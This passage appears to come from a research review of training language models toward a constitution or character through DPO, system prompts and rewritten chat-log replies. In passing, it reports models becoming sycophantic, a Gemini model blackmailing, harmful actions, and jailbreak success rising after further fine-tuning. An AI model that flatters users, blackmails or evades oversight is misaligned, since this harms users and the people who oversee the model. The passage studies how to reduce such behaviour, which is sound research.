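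Arora and colleagues conclude that all the values made models more sycophantic. Their evidence is mainly a rise in validating language, which can be appropriate when a user is upset. They did not test whether the models abandoned correct answers or endorsed bad plans. Average TruthfulQA scores rose in the released versions of Llama and Mistral, so there is no sign that those models began accepting more misconceptions.

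It is also unclear how much of this came from the training data. Besides DPO, the researchers tried a system prompt that told the model to express the value. The figures are the average share of replies that expressed the target value:

| Model | Neither | DPO only | System prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | 1.6% | 10.5% | 1.9% | 26.2% |
| Mistral, released | 2.8% | 4.5% | 42.9% | 48.8% |
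| Llama 3.1, released | 2.8% | 4.3% | 16.2% | 21.5% |

DPO alone barely changed the released models. The published changes in refusals come from models with both DPO and the system prompt, so the prompt may have caused much of the effect. Comparing side effects after DPO alone would settle this.

The results still give developers a reason to test more than the value they chose. A constitution that asks for warmth could produce a model that validates bad decisions, and one that asks for creativity could weaken refusals. Maiya and colleagues found that, of their two kindest characters, the one focused on human flourishing became more concerned with ethics and less sycophantic than the loving one.

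### Real prompts with written replies

A developer can combine the varied prompts in a chat log with replies written for a purpose. Olmo 3 pairs WildChat prompts with new replies, which its developers chose for quality rather than to teach a stated character. Minder and colleagues used replies meant to teach a character. Their SFT set has 300,000 conversations, 90 percent with prompts from WildChat and the rest with prompts from safety datasets. A Qwen model wrote the replies under instructions to follow the constitution.

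Replacing the original replies with the written ones, while keeping the same prompts, reduced risky choices in the dilemmas much more in models that had seen the comments throughout pretraining than in ordinary models. The extra benefit from this pretraining was much smaller for following the constitution and resisting jailbreaks. The clearest advantage of the recipe on WildChat prompts therefore depended on changes to pretraining, which few developers can afford.

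For models with ordinary pretraining, the best evidence comes from Anthropic's advice data, which used synthetic prompts. Rewriting the replies reduced harmful actions from 19 percent to about 1 percent. Google DeepMind's experiments also showed that new replies to the same prompts could stop a Gemini model from blackmailing. None of these studies compared training only on real prompts with training only on synthetic prompts, using the same teacher and constitution, so we don't know how much the real prompts add.

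Real prompts may also leave out the situations a constitution is about. Few people ask a chatbot whether to evade oversight at work, so Maiya and colleagues and Anthropic wrote prompts for their principles. Minder and colleagues found that a small supplement can be enough for some purposes. Resistance to jailbreaks improved sharply when safety prompts made up 5 percent of the SFT data, and only modestly more when their share was higher.

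Generating the replies takes fairly little compute. At WildChat's average of 441 tokens, 300,000 replies would come to about 132 million tokens, compared with 2.7 billion for the comments Minder and colleagues added to pretraining. Checking quality takes more human effort. For their comments, Minder and colleagues reviewed samples by hand, calibrated an automatic judge and tuned the instructions for each candidate model before choosing one.

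The recipe also loses some of a chat log's value, because users' later messages respond to the original replies and may not fit the new ones. Minder and colleagues used single-turn conversations, which avoids the mismatch but removes all examples of users pushing back. A developer who wants to teach a model to handle objections has to simulate the user's next message or find logged objections that still fit the new reply.

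The effects do not always last. When Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples, the success rate of simple jailbreaks rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent. Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples to the chemistry data kept the rate at about 2 percent. Developers who fine-tune a model again may therefore need to reuse some of the original data.

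Even when replies are written carefully, the designer has to make choices that experiments can't settle. Suppose a WildChat user asks whether abortion should be legal. The designer could want a balanced discussion, a refusal to take sides or a stated position, and a constitution that requires only honesty and kindness allows all three. The teacher will then answer in its usual way, and the student will learn the teacher's stance on abortion too.
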